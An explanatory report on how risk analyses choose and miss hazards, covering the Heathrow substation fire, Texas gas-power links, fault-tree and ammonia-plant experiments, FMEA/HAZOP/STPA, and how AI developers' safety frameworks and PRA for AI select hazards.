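Heathrow's technical staff knew that losing one of the airport's three supply points would cut power to part of the airport. Each point served different areas, and the three were not normally connected because linking them could send damaging currents through the airport's cables. If one failed, engineers would have to switch its load to the others by hand, which they expected to take 10 to 12 hours. The airport had practised for other power cuts, but NESO found no evidence that it had practised for the loss of a supply point. A separate review for the airport found that people outside the technical team knew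 less about how long such an outage could last.

In a fault tree for closing Heathrow, the three supply points would sit under an OR gate, because losing any one of them would stop operations for hours. They are therefore not redundant, and adding more supply points of this kind makes closure more likely.

Heathrow accepted this risk because it expected the outside network to be very reliable, which was reasonable as a general view. Britain's transmission system was 99.99993% reliable in 2023/24, equivalent to about 22 seconds without power a year. If all of that time came from 10-hour outages, an average supply point would have one about every 1,600 years, and an airport that needed all three of its supply points would close about every 540 years.

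National Grid had a record of a dangerous fault at the North Hyde substation that made an outage more likely there than at an average substation. Heathrow knew how serious the consequences of an outage would be. A risk assessment needs information about both likelihood and consequences, and each organisation had only one of these.

The manual switching went roughly as planned, but it was too slow to keep the airport open. Engineers began at about 2 am, and all the terminals had power again by 10.56 am.

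### Registers, maps and exercises

Texas enacted Senate Bill 3 in June 2021. The law requires regulators to decide which gas facilities count as critical customers, and only facilities prepared for severe weather can qualify. A state committee must map the electricity supply chain, including the gas facilities that serve power stations, and update the map every year. The law also requires at least one load-shedding drill each summer and each winter. Identifying critical gas facilities and coordinating load shedding have since become part of the wider American response, according to POWER's *Five Winters After Uri* (Uri was the 2021 storm).

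Each customer added to a register of critical customers makes load shedding harder to share among the rest. At the worst point in 2021, ERCOT had to cut off up to 28% of demand while keeping at least another 25% in reserve for automatic disconnection in an emergency. With hospitals and other critical customers also protected, local companies had too few circuits left to rotate the blackouts, and some homes went without power for days. Protecting every gas well would make this worse, so regulators have to identify the wells and plants that power stations depend on most.

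Britain is building a map called the CNI Knowledge Base, which covers 13 sectors of critical national infrastructure, such as energy, transport and water. Government departments list each sector's essential functions, the equipment those functions need and their links to other sectors. When NESO reported in 2025, the departments had not finished assessing how a failure in one sector would affect the others. The work depends partly on information that companies provide voluntarily.

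Secrecy is another obstacle. The list of critical sites could help an attacker, so the government does not tell network companies which of their customers are on it. NESO recommended that operators of critical sites discuss their electricity supplies openly with the networks, and that plans for a power failure include a way to bring all the organisations together. After the North Hyde fire, the technical staff of the companies involved had no joint forum until 24 March, three days after the airport closed.

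A map of Heathrow's dependence on North Hyde would need to show what stops when the supply fails, how soon it stops and how long recovery takes. Everyone already knew that North Hyde supplies Heathrow, so a map showing only that would not have helped. Some links run through a third party, such as a supplier shared by several AI developers, and an agreement between two organisations may not cover them.

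### Gas and power in the winter of 2026

FERC and NERC published the latest official review, *System Performance Review of the Winter 2026 Arctic Cold Period*, in September. They found no significant disruption to the gas or electricity system during the severe cold of January and February 2026, which included Winter Storms Fern and Gianna. Gas production fell moderately, and some suppliers briefly declared that they could not meet their contracts, according to T&D World's *FERC, NERC Review Finds Bulk-Power System Improvements During Winter 2026* (2026). FERC and NERC still called for better coordination between the two industries and more gas infrastructure.

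Power station failures were similar in scale to those of January 2025, but FERC reported improvements over earlier storms. Howland (2026) reports in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms* that better preparation and power transfers between regions helped operators avoid planned blackouts. Some Texas power stations now have extra fuel on site, according to ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026).

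This is good evidence that gas wells and power stations cope better with cold, but weaker evidence that the loop between gas and electricity has gone. There were no planned blackouts, so the operators never had to test whether the new lists would keep gas facilities running.

The margin was also small, and Jim Robb, NERC's president, called Fern "a near-miss event". POWER reports that grid operators declared 26 energy emergencies, two of them at the highest level, and that for several days all of New England's gas-fired generation relied on deliveries of liquefied natural gas. Robb noted that the storm was less cold than first forecast and that school and business closures had reduced demand.

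Grid Strategies' *Winter Storm Fern Shows the Value of Transmission and Diverse Generation* is more critical of gas. At peak demand, gas-fired stations on three large grids in the central and eastern United States produced 114,136 MW, or 69% of the capacity that planners had credited to them. This total alone does not show how much of the shortfall came from a lack of fuel.

Gas producers can also reduce their electricity use without being cut off. ERCOT (2026) estimated that oil and gas operations reduced their demand by about 4,200 MW during Fern, or 5% of the peak it would otherwise have expected. This relieves the grid, but it also reduces power stations' fuel supply if any of the idle equipment provides their gas.

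### Is backup a better investment than mapping?

A complete map of dependencies may not be worth making. A thousand organisations have 999,000 possible one-way links between them, before counting links through third parties, and every new contract or cable can make the map out of date. Backup power also works when nobody foresaw the cause of the failure. Three large data centres that lost their supply from North Hyde kept running on their own generators, though their operators knew nothing about the faulty bushing.

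Mapping dependencies takes far less work if analysts start with a few services that must not stop and trace their supplies backwards, rather than examining every pair of organisations. Some of the links they find will be cheap to fix. In Texas, a gas plant could get protection from load shedding by submitting an application form, whereas backup generators for every plant would be expensive.

Backup can also fail for the same reason as the main supply, or take too long to start. A second gas contract gives a power station little protection if both suppliers use the same frozen wells, but oil stored beside the station can keep it running until the oil runs out. Heathrow had two working supply points throughout the fire but needed hours to connect them to the terminals that had lost power. For essential services, backup is probably the better first investment, as long as the owner tests it and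 checks what it depends on.

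## Experiments on what analysts and methods miss

Accidents or inspections revealed most of the missing hazards in the cases so far. Researchers have also studied omissions directly by removing known causes from a fault tree or asking several teams to assess the same plant.

### The car that would not start

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice when causes are missing from a fault tree. The full version of the tree, for the event "a car fails to start", had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

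Other readers saw a tree with three of the branches removed. The causes on those branches still existed, so the readers should have moved them to "all other problems". In the first shortened tree, the missing branches were the starting system, ignition and vandalism. Readers of the full tree had given these 19.5%, 14.4% and 5.1% of failures, and "all other problems" 7.8%, so the correct share for "all other problems" was

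7.8 + 19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 = 46.8%.

| Tree | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 7.8% | – |
| Without starting system, ignition and vandalism | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Without battery, fuel system and other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |

Most of the missing share went to the branches readers could still see. In the first shortened tree, for example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

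The students' estimate for "all other problems" rose by only 16% of the correct amount with one shortened tree and 28% with the other. Experienced garage mechanics did better, but their estimate rose by only about half as much as it should have. When Fischhoff and colleagues split one branch into two, readers gave the two together a larger share than the single branch received. Adding more detail had little effect.

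The "correct" shares come from other people's estimates rather than repair records, so the experiment shows that people judged the same causes inconsistently, but not which group's estimates were more accurate.

In *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tried to separate three explanations for why people underestimate the causes missing from a fault tree. One is availability, meaning that people find it hard to think of causes that are not in front of them. Another is ambiguity, because when the ignition branch is missing, a reader may reasonably count a broken ignition switch under "other engine problems". The third is credibility, since readers may trust the tree's author to have included everything important. They varied how believable the tree's cover story was, and separately observed people as they thought of causes.

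If ambiguity explains the effect, it is less worrying, because the reader has remembered the cause but put it on a different branch. Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued in 1988 that readers redefine the remaining branches in this way. In the same year, Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Russo found the original effect among hospitality managers judging why a restaurant might fail, and attributed it to availability.

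Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler included the car experiment in a more general account, called support theory, in 1994. In this theory, a person judges the probability of A against B as

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for each. If A consists of two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, then s(A) is at most s(A₁) + s(A₂), because naming the parts brings more evidence to mind. In one of their studies, people estimated that natural causes accounted for 58% of deaths in the United States. When the question listed heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the estimates added up to 73%.

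A reviewer of a PRA is in much the same position as a reader of the shortened tree. If availability is the main problem, reviewers should write their own list of hazards before they open the analysts' list. If credibility is the main problem, telling reviewers that the analysts' list has known gaps would help more.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

The European ASSURANCE project tested professional analysts who had to make their own lists, rather than readers as in the car experiment. Between 1998 and 2001, seven teams from research institutes, consultancies, a university and a safety regulator each assessed the same ammonia storage plant. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes the plant, which had a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten 100-tonne pressurised tanks, a pipeline, a ship terminal and a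 truck station. The plant was real, but the organisers invented its surroundings to keep it anonymous.

In an earlier exercise, from 1988 to 1990, 11 teams also produced very different results, but the organisers could not trace the causes in enough detail. The new project therefore compared the teams after each stage (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000, *ASSURANCE*).

Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues report in *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses* that no two teams identified hazards in exactly the same way. Some worked back from a major ammonia release to its causes, some worked forward from individual faults, and others went through the plant area by area with checklists from past accidents. Every team found the most severe accidents, but each also listed some scenarios that other teams did not.

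This agreement is reassuring for decisions about how close to the plant people may live. But Lauridsen and colleagues warn that extending the result to accident prevention would be misleading, because the methods differ greatly in how well they identify the causes of a release and the measures that would stop it. For example, two teams might both list a broken pipe, but only one might notice that a truck could hit it.

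The organisers gave all the teams 11 reference accidents so that their results could be compared, and six teams estimated yearly frequencies. Some of the differences between the estimates came from misunderstandings about the plant, so the teams recalculated with the same pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries. The table shows the highest estimate divided by the lowest for six of the accidents.

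| Accident | First estimates | After common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Pressurised tank ruptures | 26 | 33 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 615 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

For the 10-inch pipe, the teams had considered lengths from 10 to 900 metres, and one had assumed that the pipe was in use for only 20 hours a year. Agreeing on these facts removed most of the difference. Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that the recalculated estimates generally differed by one or two orders of magnitude, except for the truck's unloading arm. But in their results, the estimates for four of the 11 accidents still differed by more than a factor of 100, and the range for the truck's tank widened.

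The team with the highest estimate for the truck's unloading arm considered four causes of the accident: a mechanical break, unintended movement of the truck, a defective flange and a badly connected flange. Published failure rates existed only for the first, so the team guessed the other three, and those guesses dominated its result of 2.1 × 10⁻³ a year. The other five estimates were between 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ and 6 × 10⁻⁶. Lauridsen and colleagues call the high figure exceptionally pessimistic. They may be right, but the comparison doesn't rule out that the other teams omitted a real cause because they had no data for it.

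The seventh team gave no frequencies and instead counted how many independent failures each accident would need. It ranked a break of the ship's unloading arm among the least likely accidents because it would take more than three failures. Four of the six other teams had ranked it as the most likely. Counting failures ignores how likely each failure is, and it can miss a common cause that produces several of them together.

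### Why the ammonia results differed

Teams also disagreed about what the accidents were. For "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some assumed the tank vanished and released all its ammonia at once. Others assumed the inner steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held the liquid, and one team considered only the loss of 40% of the roof. Each of these scenarios could be sensible.

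Scientific knowledge was weakest for ammonia spilling from a ship's tank into the water. The teams' sources gave figures from 8% to 60% for the share that would evaporate. For the same weather, estimates of the distance at which the cloud could still kill about 1% of people ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

These differences also affected the final risk maps. The teams calculated the area where a person who stayed in one place all year would have at least a 10⁻⁵ chance of being killed by an accident at the plant. For the five teams with comparable results, the average radius of this area ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres, so the largest area was about 110 times the smallest. A local authority could have approved or refused the same houses depending on which team it hired.

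The exercise may have exaggerated the disagreement. The teams made a single two-day visit and sent later questions through the organisers, whereas an analyst on an ordinary project can keep asking the plant's staff. But the teams knew that others would compare their work, which would tend to make them more careful.

An analyst's own error range is a poor measure of this kind of disagreement. Lauridsen and colleagues describe an earlier European exercise on system reliability in which each team's range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' central estimates. The Lewis review had made a similar criticism of the Reactor Safety Study.

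The project's organisers recommended standard methods and common failure data for Europe. These would make results easier to compare, and the 10-inch pipe shows how much agreement on basic facts can help. They would also make agreement between teams' results less informative, because teams with the same checklist would tend to omit the same hazards.

### FMEA, HAZOP and STPA on one tank

The method analysts use affects which questions they ask. Suppose a pump fills a chemical tank. A sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a controller, which closes the inlet valve when the tank is 90% full. An operator watches the level on a screen and can also close the valve.

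In **failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA)**, analysts list every component, the ways it can fail and the effects of each failure. Here they would find that the tank overflows if a valve sticks open or a sensor reads too low. FMEA covers single component failures thoroughly. Analysts usually consider one failure at a time, so they give less attention to combinations of failures and to accidents in which nothing breaks.

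A **hazard and operability study (HAZOP)** starts from the process. A team that includes people who design and run the plant reviews its drawings section by section, combining guide words such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "other than" with quantities such as flow and pressure. "More flow" might lead someone to mention that a new delivery pump fills the tank faster than the valve can close. "Reverse flow" might prompt them to ask whether the tank could drain back through the hose, and "other than" whether a driver could deliver the wrong chemical. The guide words only prompt discussion, so the result depends on who takes part.

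**System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)** starts from control. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it to find accidents caused by unsafe interactions as well as by broken parts. It has four stages:

1. **Define the purpose of the analysis.** Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as injury from the chemical, and the system states that could lead to them, such as a level above the tank's safe limit. They turn each state into a constraint: the level must stay below the limit.
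2. **Model the control structure.** They draw who or what controls the process, the commands each controller can give and the feedback it receives. In this example, the operator can override the controller, the controller commands the valve, and the sensor reports the level to both.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** For each command, they ask when giving it, or failing to give it, would be dangerous.
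4. **Identify loss scenarios.** They work out why each unsafe action might happen, and why a correct command might not be carried out. They then write requirements to prevent these scenarios.

In STPA, "hazard" means the dangerous state in the first stage, which is narrower than a source of harm. Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, describe it as a state in which no loss has happened yet but one could follow. They note that a "loss" can be anything stakeholders find unacceptable, including reputational damage. They have applied the method to software that shortlists job applicants.

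The third stage considers four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For "close the valve", they could be:

| Type of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | The tank passes 90% and the valve stays open |
| The controller gives it at a dangerous moment | The valve shuts against a pump at full pressure and the hose bursts |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The valve starts to close only when the tank is already full |
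| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The signal ends before the valve has fully closed |

In the fourth stage, the analysts ask why the controller might leave the valve open above 90%. Someone who knows the sensor explains that it tests itself for 15 minutes every day and repeats its last reading during the test. The tank fills by 2% a minute. If the test begins when the tank is 80% full, the true level passes 90% after five minutes and reaches the top after ten. The reading stays at 80% for both the controller and the operator, and the tank overflows for five minutes before the test ends, even though every component has worked as its designers intended.

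A HAZOP team might also find this by discussing "more level", and an FMEA analyst might find it by listing "sends an old reading" as a way for the sensor to fail. But STPA requires analysts to ask about feedback for every command, so they are less likely to skip the question.

None of the three methods is well suited to finding spatial dependencies. For example, a washroom pipe might run above the cabinet that holds both the controller and the operator's alarm. The component list and the control diagram would not show the pipe, and a HAZOP drawing of the chemical process would probably omit it too. Analysts would need a walkdown or a zonal analysis to find it.

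STPA also doesn't estimate how often its scenarios will occur. This is useful for software, where nobody has a reliable failure rate for a misunderstood requirement. But a long analysis can produce hundreds of scenarios, and the owner has to decide which to fix first without frequencies to rank them.

### Comparisons at EPRI and Google

In 2013, EPRI published a comparison of hazard analysis methods for digital control systems. Its analysts applied several methods, including FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP and STPA, to examples from nuclear plants. One example was the control system for a steam-driven pump that supplies cooling water to a reactor.

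Leveson has said in her lectures that a real plant with this design had already had an incident that the analysts did not know about, and that only the STPA analysis, which took two graduate students two weeks, identified how it could happen. Hiding the incident strengthened the experiment because it prevented the analysts from working backwards from the answer.

A single incident is still weak evidence for ranking the methods. Leveson's account names five. If each had an even chance of finding any given incident, independently of the others, the chance that exactly one would find this one is

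5 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 16%,

and the chance that it would be STPA alone is about 3%. The result therefore favours STPA, but different people applied the different methods, so skill could explain some of the difference. Leveson also has an obvious interest in the outcome. EPRI itself went on to develop a procedure that combines STPA with fault trees, which suggests that it saw them as complementary.

Google engineers have used STPA on software. In 2024, two of them, Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss, described an automatic system that adjusts how much computing capacity each Google service may use. In 2021 the system received wrong information about a service's needs, cut that service's allowance too far and caused an outage. Analysts could miss this scenario if they searched for crashed components, but asking what happens when the feedback is wrong leads directly to it.

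The example explains the method well, but it is open to hindsight bias, which EPRI avoided. Engineers who know how an outage happened can easily recognise its cause among many possible scenarios. A stronger test would give two teams of analysts the design as it stood before the outage and the same number of hours to study it. One team would use the method, and the other would use FMEA or simply discuss the design. The test would count everything the teams reported, and people who didn't know which method each team had used would judge the reports.

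### Language models as hazard analysts

In a study published in 2025, Yi Qi and colleagues tested ChatGPT on STPA hazard analyses of a car's automatic emergency brake and a system that manages electricity demand. They compared different ways of dividing the work between people and the model, using human experts' analyses as the standard. ChatGPT was too unreliable to use without human involvement, but with carefully designed collaboration it could sometimes do better than the experts. Neither a more complex system description nor general advice on writing prompts made a statistically significant difference.

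The first version of the study appeared in April 2023. Models have improved greatly since then, so the performance it measured is out of date, but it is still difficult to choose a standard for comparison.

Researchers usually want two figures: coverage, the share of real hazards that the model lists, and the false alarm rate, the share of its suggestions that are wrong. Both depend on the reference list. Suppose experts have listed 40 hazards and a model suggests 100. Thirty match the experts' list, so the model's coverage appears to be 75% and its false alarm rate 70%. Reviewers then examine the other 70 suggestions and decide that 20 are real hazards the experts had missed. The reference list grows to 60, and the results change:

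| Measure | Against the experts' list | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Real hazards on the reference list | 40 | 60 |
| Model's coverage | 75% | 83% |
| Model's false alarm rate | 70% | 50% |
| Experts' coverage | 100% | 67% |

The experts scored 100% at first only because their own list was the standard. The review makes the comparison fairer, but it adds the reviewers' judgement, and they may accept a suggestion because it sounds plausible. If each wrong suggestion takes 20 minutes to reject, the 50 false alarms take up nearly 17 hours of specialists' time. That may be worthwhile to find 20 real hazards, provided the reviewers don't become careless after the first few dozen suggestions.

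If a model's training data included a textbook analysis of the same emergency brake, a high score may partly reflect memory. Plants with no published hazard analysis, or recent incidents, would make a better test.

### Why nobody can measure coverage of unknown hazards

In all of these experiments, somebody already knew the answer or decided it afterwards. Fischhoff and colleagues knew which branches they had removed, and EPRI's organisers knew about the incident. The results show how often people find hazards that an experimenter can recognise, but not how often they find hazards that nobody has recognised yet.

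A method that biologists use to count animals seems to offer a way round this. Suppose one team lists 40 hazards at a plant, another lists 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it found the same share of all hazards, the total is

40 × 30 / 24 = 50.

The two lists contain 46 different hazards between them, so about four remain to be found.

This estimate works only if the teams search independently and every hazard is about equally easy to find. In practice, both teams find the obvious hazards, which makes the overlap larger and the estimated total too low. Suppose the plant also has 20 hazards that neither team could have thought of, like the aircraft insulation that burned after passing its official fire test. The true total is then 70, but the estimate is still 50 because the two lists haven't changed. Adding more teams would not help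 if they all missed the same hazards. A language model trained on the human team's handbooks may also miss some of the hazards that the team misses.

The ASSURANCE organisers did not try to quantify completeness. Because the teams' sets of causes overlapped only partly and their models could not take the same inputs, Lauridsen and colleagues could only describe the differences in words. The "reasonable assurance" that the Lewis review wanted is also a judgement about evidence and does not require a measured percentage.

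The most direct test is to freeze a hazard list today and record every later accident whose cause is missing from it. This is slow for rare hazards, because most would cause no accident for decades. Recording near misses and inspection findings as well would give results sooner. Kewaunee's missing check valves, for example, would have counted as an omission even though no flood had ever come up through the drains.

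## How risk models for advanced AI choose their hazards

The largest AI developers publish the hazards they watch for, so anyone can record later accidents that their lists left out. The lists are short and mostly cover disasters that could kill thousands of people. Researchers have proposed ways to make them longer, including a version of PRA adapted to AI.

### Four published lists

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind develop some of the most capable AI models. Each has a safety framework that lists a few dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards the company plans to apply when a model reaches them. All three companies have also signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with part of the EU's AI Act.

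The companies revise their frameworks often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Framework | Hazards on the list | How new hazards join it | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Anthropic reviews its threat models in regular Risk Reports | Harm short of a catastrophe |
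| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | OpenAI studies five further hazards, such as AI that copies itself, and may add them later | Persuasion, and anything that fails five criteria |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, models that resist human control | Staff trace foreseeable paths to severe harm and identify the capabilities each path needs | Harm that is less than severe |
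| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Developers must search for others, using broad types of harm, the model's features and reports of incidents and near misses | Less capable models, and harm that does not spread widely |

OpenAI tracks a hazard only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either sudden or irreversible. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a form of screening, but it also lets OpenAI leave out a hazard because nobody knows how to measure it yet. OpenAI keeps several such hazards on a research list, which at least stops people from forgetting them.

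The lists also differ. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. Both decisions may be defensible, since OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other policies. But someone who read only one list would get a different idea of the main dangers than someone who read only the other.

The EU Code has the most explicit procedure for finding hazards. Developers start from five broad types of harm, such as harm to public health or fundamental rights, and list the risks of each type that their model could pose. They then write scenarios for the serious risks. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, note that the Code also explicitly asks developers to model these risks.

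Touzet and colleagues treat a capability score as one input to the risk model, because the harm also depends on who uses the AI, what they target and which steps follow. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, criticise the developers' frameworks for focusing on misuse and particular technical skills while neglecting interactions between capabilities or between AI systems. They also object that the frameworks test present abilities against fixed milestones and so give little warning of a sudden jump in ability.

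A short list of hazards can miss an accident like this hypothetical one. An AI coding assistant writes a faulty routine for the pumps that add caustic soda to drinking water to make it less acidic. The code goes to an outside build service, which turns many customers' code into finished programs and sends out the updates. A water utility installs the update, its pumps add far too much caustic soda, and several people die.

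Nobody attacked the utility, and the assistant was acting only on its user's request. A few deaths would be far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. The EU Code's examples of risks to consider include major accidents and damage to critical infrastructure, so the Code could cover this accident, but only if somebody at the AI company thought of it.

### What a system can do, know and reach

Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, designed their method, PRA for AI, to find hazards of this kind. They chose breadth over depth, on the view that a mediocre answer to the right question is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Assessors work through four categories:

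| Category | Meaning | In the water example |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the system can do | Write programs and use software tools |
| Domain knowledge | Specialist subjects it knows | Software engineering and control equipment |
| Affordances | Inputs, settings and surroundings that let it act | Permission to send code to the build service |
| Impact domains | Where harm occurs | Public infrastructure and people's health |

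The categories divide into ten groups, which divide into features of the system, then clusters of hazards, then single hazards. The upper levels are supposed to cover everything, but the lowest levels contain only examples, so assessors have to add hazards relevant to the system they are studying. They can take ideas from catalogues of cyberattack methods, databases of AI incidents, specialists, or a language model whose suggestions a person checks.

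The list would therefore not already include the faulty pump routine. It would prompt an assessor to consider software engineering and access to tools, but the assessor would have to think of the waterworks without its help.

Bottleneck analysis is one of three techniques that help with this. Assessors imagine one feature at the highest level plausible for this system, keep everything else the same, and ask what new harm becomes possible. For the assistant's access to tools, they might imagine it sending code to the build service without a person's approval, so that the accident could happen without any human review.

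Assessors also consider harm from competence, when a system succeeds at something its users do not want, and from incompetence, when it fails at something they do want. The two can combine. An assistant that writes convincing pump-control code but is wrong about how pumps work could be more dangerous than one whose code looks wrong, because reviewers would trust it more.

The third technique is to examine interactions between groups. Ten groups make 45 pairs, which a team can check one by one. They also make 120 sets of three, for which Wisakanto and colleagues suggest relying on catalogues of known and imagined threats. This could be a weakness, because the water accident requires three things together: the ability to write programs, knowledge of control software and access to the build service. Checking each pair might still find the accident, but no step in the method guarantees it.

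### Tracing harm forwards and backwards

After choosing a hazard, assessors describe how it leads to harm. They can work forwards from the AI system, as in an event tree, or backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree. In the water example, the path would be:

1. The assistant can write control software.
2. It writes a routine that treats a missing sensor reading as zero.
3. The reviewer misses the fault, the build service packages the program, and the utility installs it.
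4. A sensor stops sending readings, and the pumps add far too much caustic soda.
5. People drink the water and are injured or die.

The AI developer could trace this path forwards to the build service, but might not know that one of the service's customers supplies waterworks. The utility could trace it backwards from the pump to the program and the build service, but might not know that an AI system wrote part of the code. Each would then know only half of the path, much as National Grid and Heathrow each knew only half of the risk at North Hyde. Tracing the path in both directions helps most when the two organisations compare their results.

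Assessors can also go through 26 "propagation operators", which are ways for harm to spread or grow between steps. Some describe how a problem begins, such as a malfunction, careless use or deliberate misuse. Others describe how it gets bigger:

- Accumulation: small harms add up to a large one.
- Correlation: many users or copies of a system make the same mistake.
- Accrual: an event that is unlikely in any one month becomes likely over several years.
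- Entrainment: people or companies come to depend on the system and find it hard to stop using it.

These work like the guide words in a HAZOP. For example, "correlation" could lead an assessor to ask how many other utilities use the same program. Wisakanto and colleagues expect that, for steps involving society at large, most estimates of how much the harm grows will come from structured expert judgement.

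Going through the operators is optional. The method has 11 versions of different depth. The one its designers recommend for standard assessments covers interactions between pairs but doesn't go through the operators systematically. An assessor could follow that version correctly, trace the path to a single waterworks and stop there.

### Bands and the total

Assessors place each scenario in a band for severity and a band for likelihood. The severity bands also cover money, jobs, the environment and political effects, but their boundaries come from numbers of deaths. Wisakanto and colleagues multiplied successive Fibonacci numbers (a series in which each number is the sum of the two before it), starting at 21:

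21, 21 × 34 = 714, 714 × 55 = 39,270, …

Rounded, these give boundaries of 20, 700 and 40,000 deaths, and the next two are 3.5 million and 500 million. The bands widen as the harm increases, which reflects how harm can cascade through society. The exact boundaries are a convention and do not come from accident data.

Each likelihood band covers a factor of ten. The probability applies to a fixed period, such as one year. A standard table then combines the two bands into a risk level from 0 to 9:

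| Chance during the period | 1+ deaths | 20+ | 700+ | 40,000+ | 3.5 million+ | 500 million+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
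| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

A further band, for odds longer than one in a trillion, always scores 0. Its reference example is building a perpetual motion machine.

The table makes it hard to dismiss a catastrophe for being rare. A 1-in-50-million chance of 500 million deaths gets a 6, the same as a 1-in-50 chance of 700 deaths. This is reasonable if deaths are what matters, because the expected number of deaths is similar, at 10 in the first case and 14 in the second.

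To rate the water accident, assessors would estimate the chance of each step, given the steps before it. The following values are invented. In a given year, there is a 20% chance that the assistant writes a faulty pump routine, and a 10% chance that the reviewer misses it. A particular utility has a 50% chance of installing the program. There is then a 2% chance that a sensor fails and staff do not notice the overdose in time, and a 20% chance that somebody dies:

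0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 4 × 10⁻⁵,

or 1 in 25,000. The risk level is 1.

Now suppose that 300 utilities use the same build service and could receive the same program. Once a faulty routine has got past the reviewer, each utility has a 0.2% chance of a fatal accident. If the sensors fail independently, the chance of at least one fatal accident somewhere is

0.02 × (1 − 0.998³⁰⁰) ≈ 0.009.

Some faults could affect all the utilities at once. Suppose one undetected fault in 30 depends on the calendar date, so the pumps go wrong everywhere in the same hour, before any utility can warn the others, and more than 700 people die.

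| Scenario | Chance in a year | Deaths | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident at one particular utility | 1 in 25,000 | A few | 1 |
| Accident at one or more of 300 utilities | About 1 in 110 | A few | 3 |
| Simultaneous failure on a shared date | 1 in 1,500 | More than 700 | 4 |

The assistant and its fault rate are the same in every row. The rating depends on whether the assessor notices that the utilities share a supplier.

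PRA for AI assigns each group of features the highest risk level of any scenario in it. The overall result is the highest of these levels, which would be 4 for the three scenarios above. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum so that milder scenarios would not lower the result, as they would in an average.

Taking the maximum avoids that problem but hides how smaller risks add up. If a system has 30 independent scenarios, each with a 1-in-200 chance of killing more than 700 people, each scores 5 and so does the total. But the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.995³⁰, or about 14%, which would score 7. An assessor could also lower the total by dividing one scenario into several less likely ones. Nuclear regulators guard against this with a cumulative limit on everything that analysts drop.

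Leaving any real hazard out of a nuclear PRA lowers the total, but here an omission changes the headline figure only if the missing scenario would have scored higher than all the others. This makes the figure less sensitive to small gaps, but fixing the second-worst hazard doesn't change it. Readers can avoid some of these problems by using the other outputs, which are a count of scenarios in each cell of the table and a log of the reasoning behind each one.

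### Operating domains and other industries

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, suggests starting a risk assessment from where people use the system. She borrows the term "operational design domain" from automated driving, where it means the conditions in which a car is supposed to work, such as a motorway in clear weather. She argues that assessing a general-purpose model for every conceivable use is intractable, and notes that aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general.

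Assessors using Khlaaf's method choose an application, such as health care or critical infrastructure. They then consider combinations of the people involved, the part of the system where a problem could arise, legally protected characteristics such as race or disability, and assets such as data or equipment. Even without the protected characteristics, her sample lists produce roughly 300 combinations for one application. In one of her examples, which resembles the water accident, an invalid number from a calculation in a self-driving car reaches the speed limit setting and makes the car accelerate out of control.

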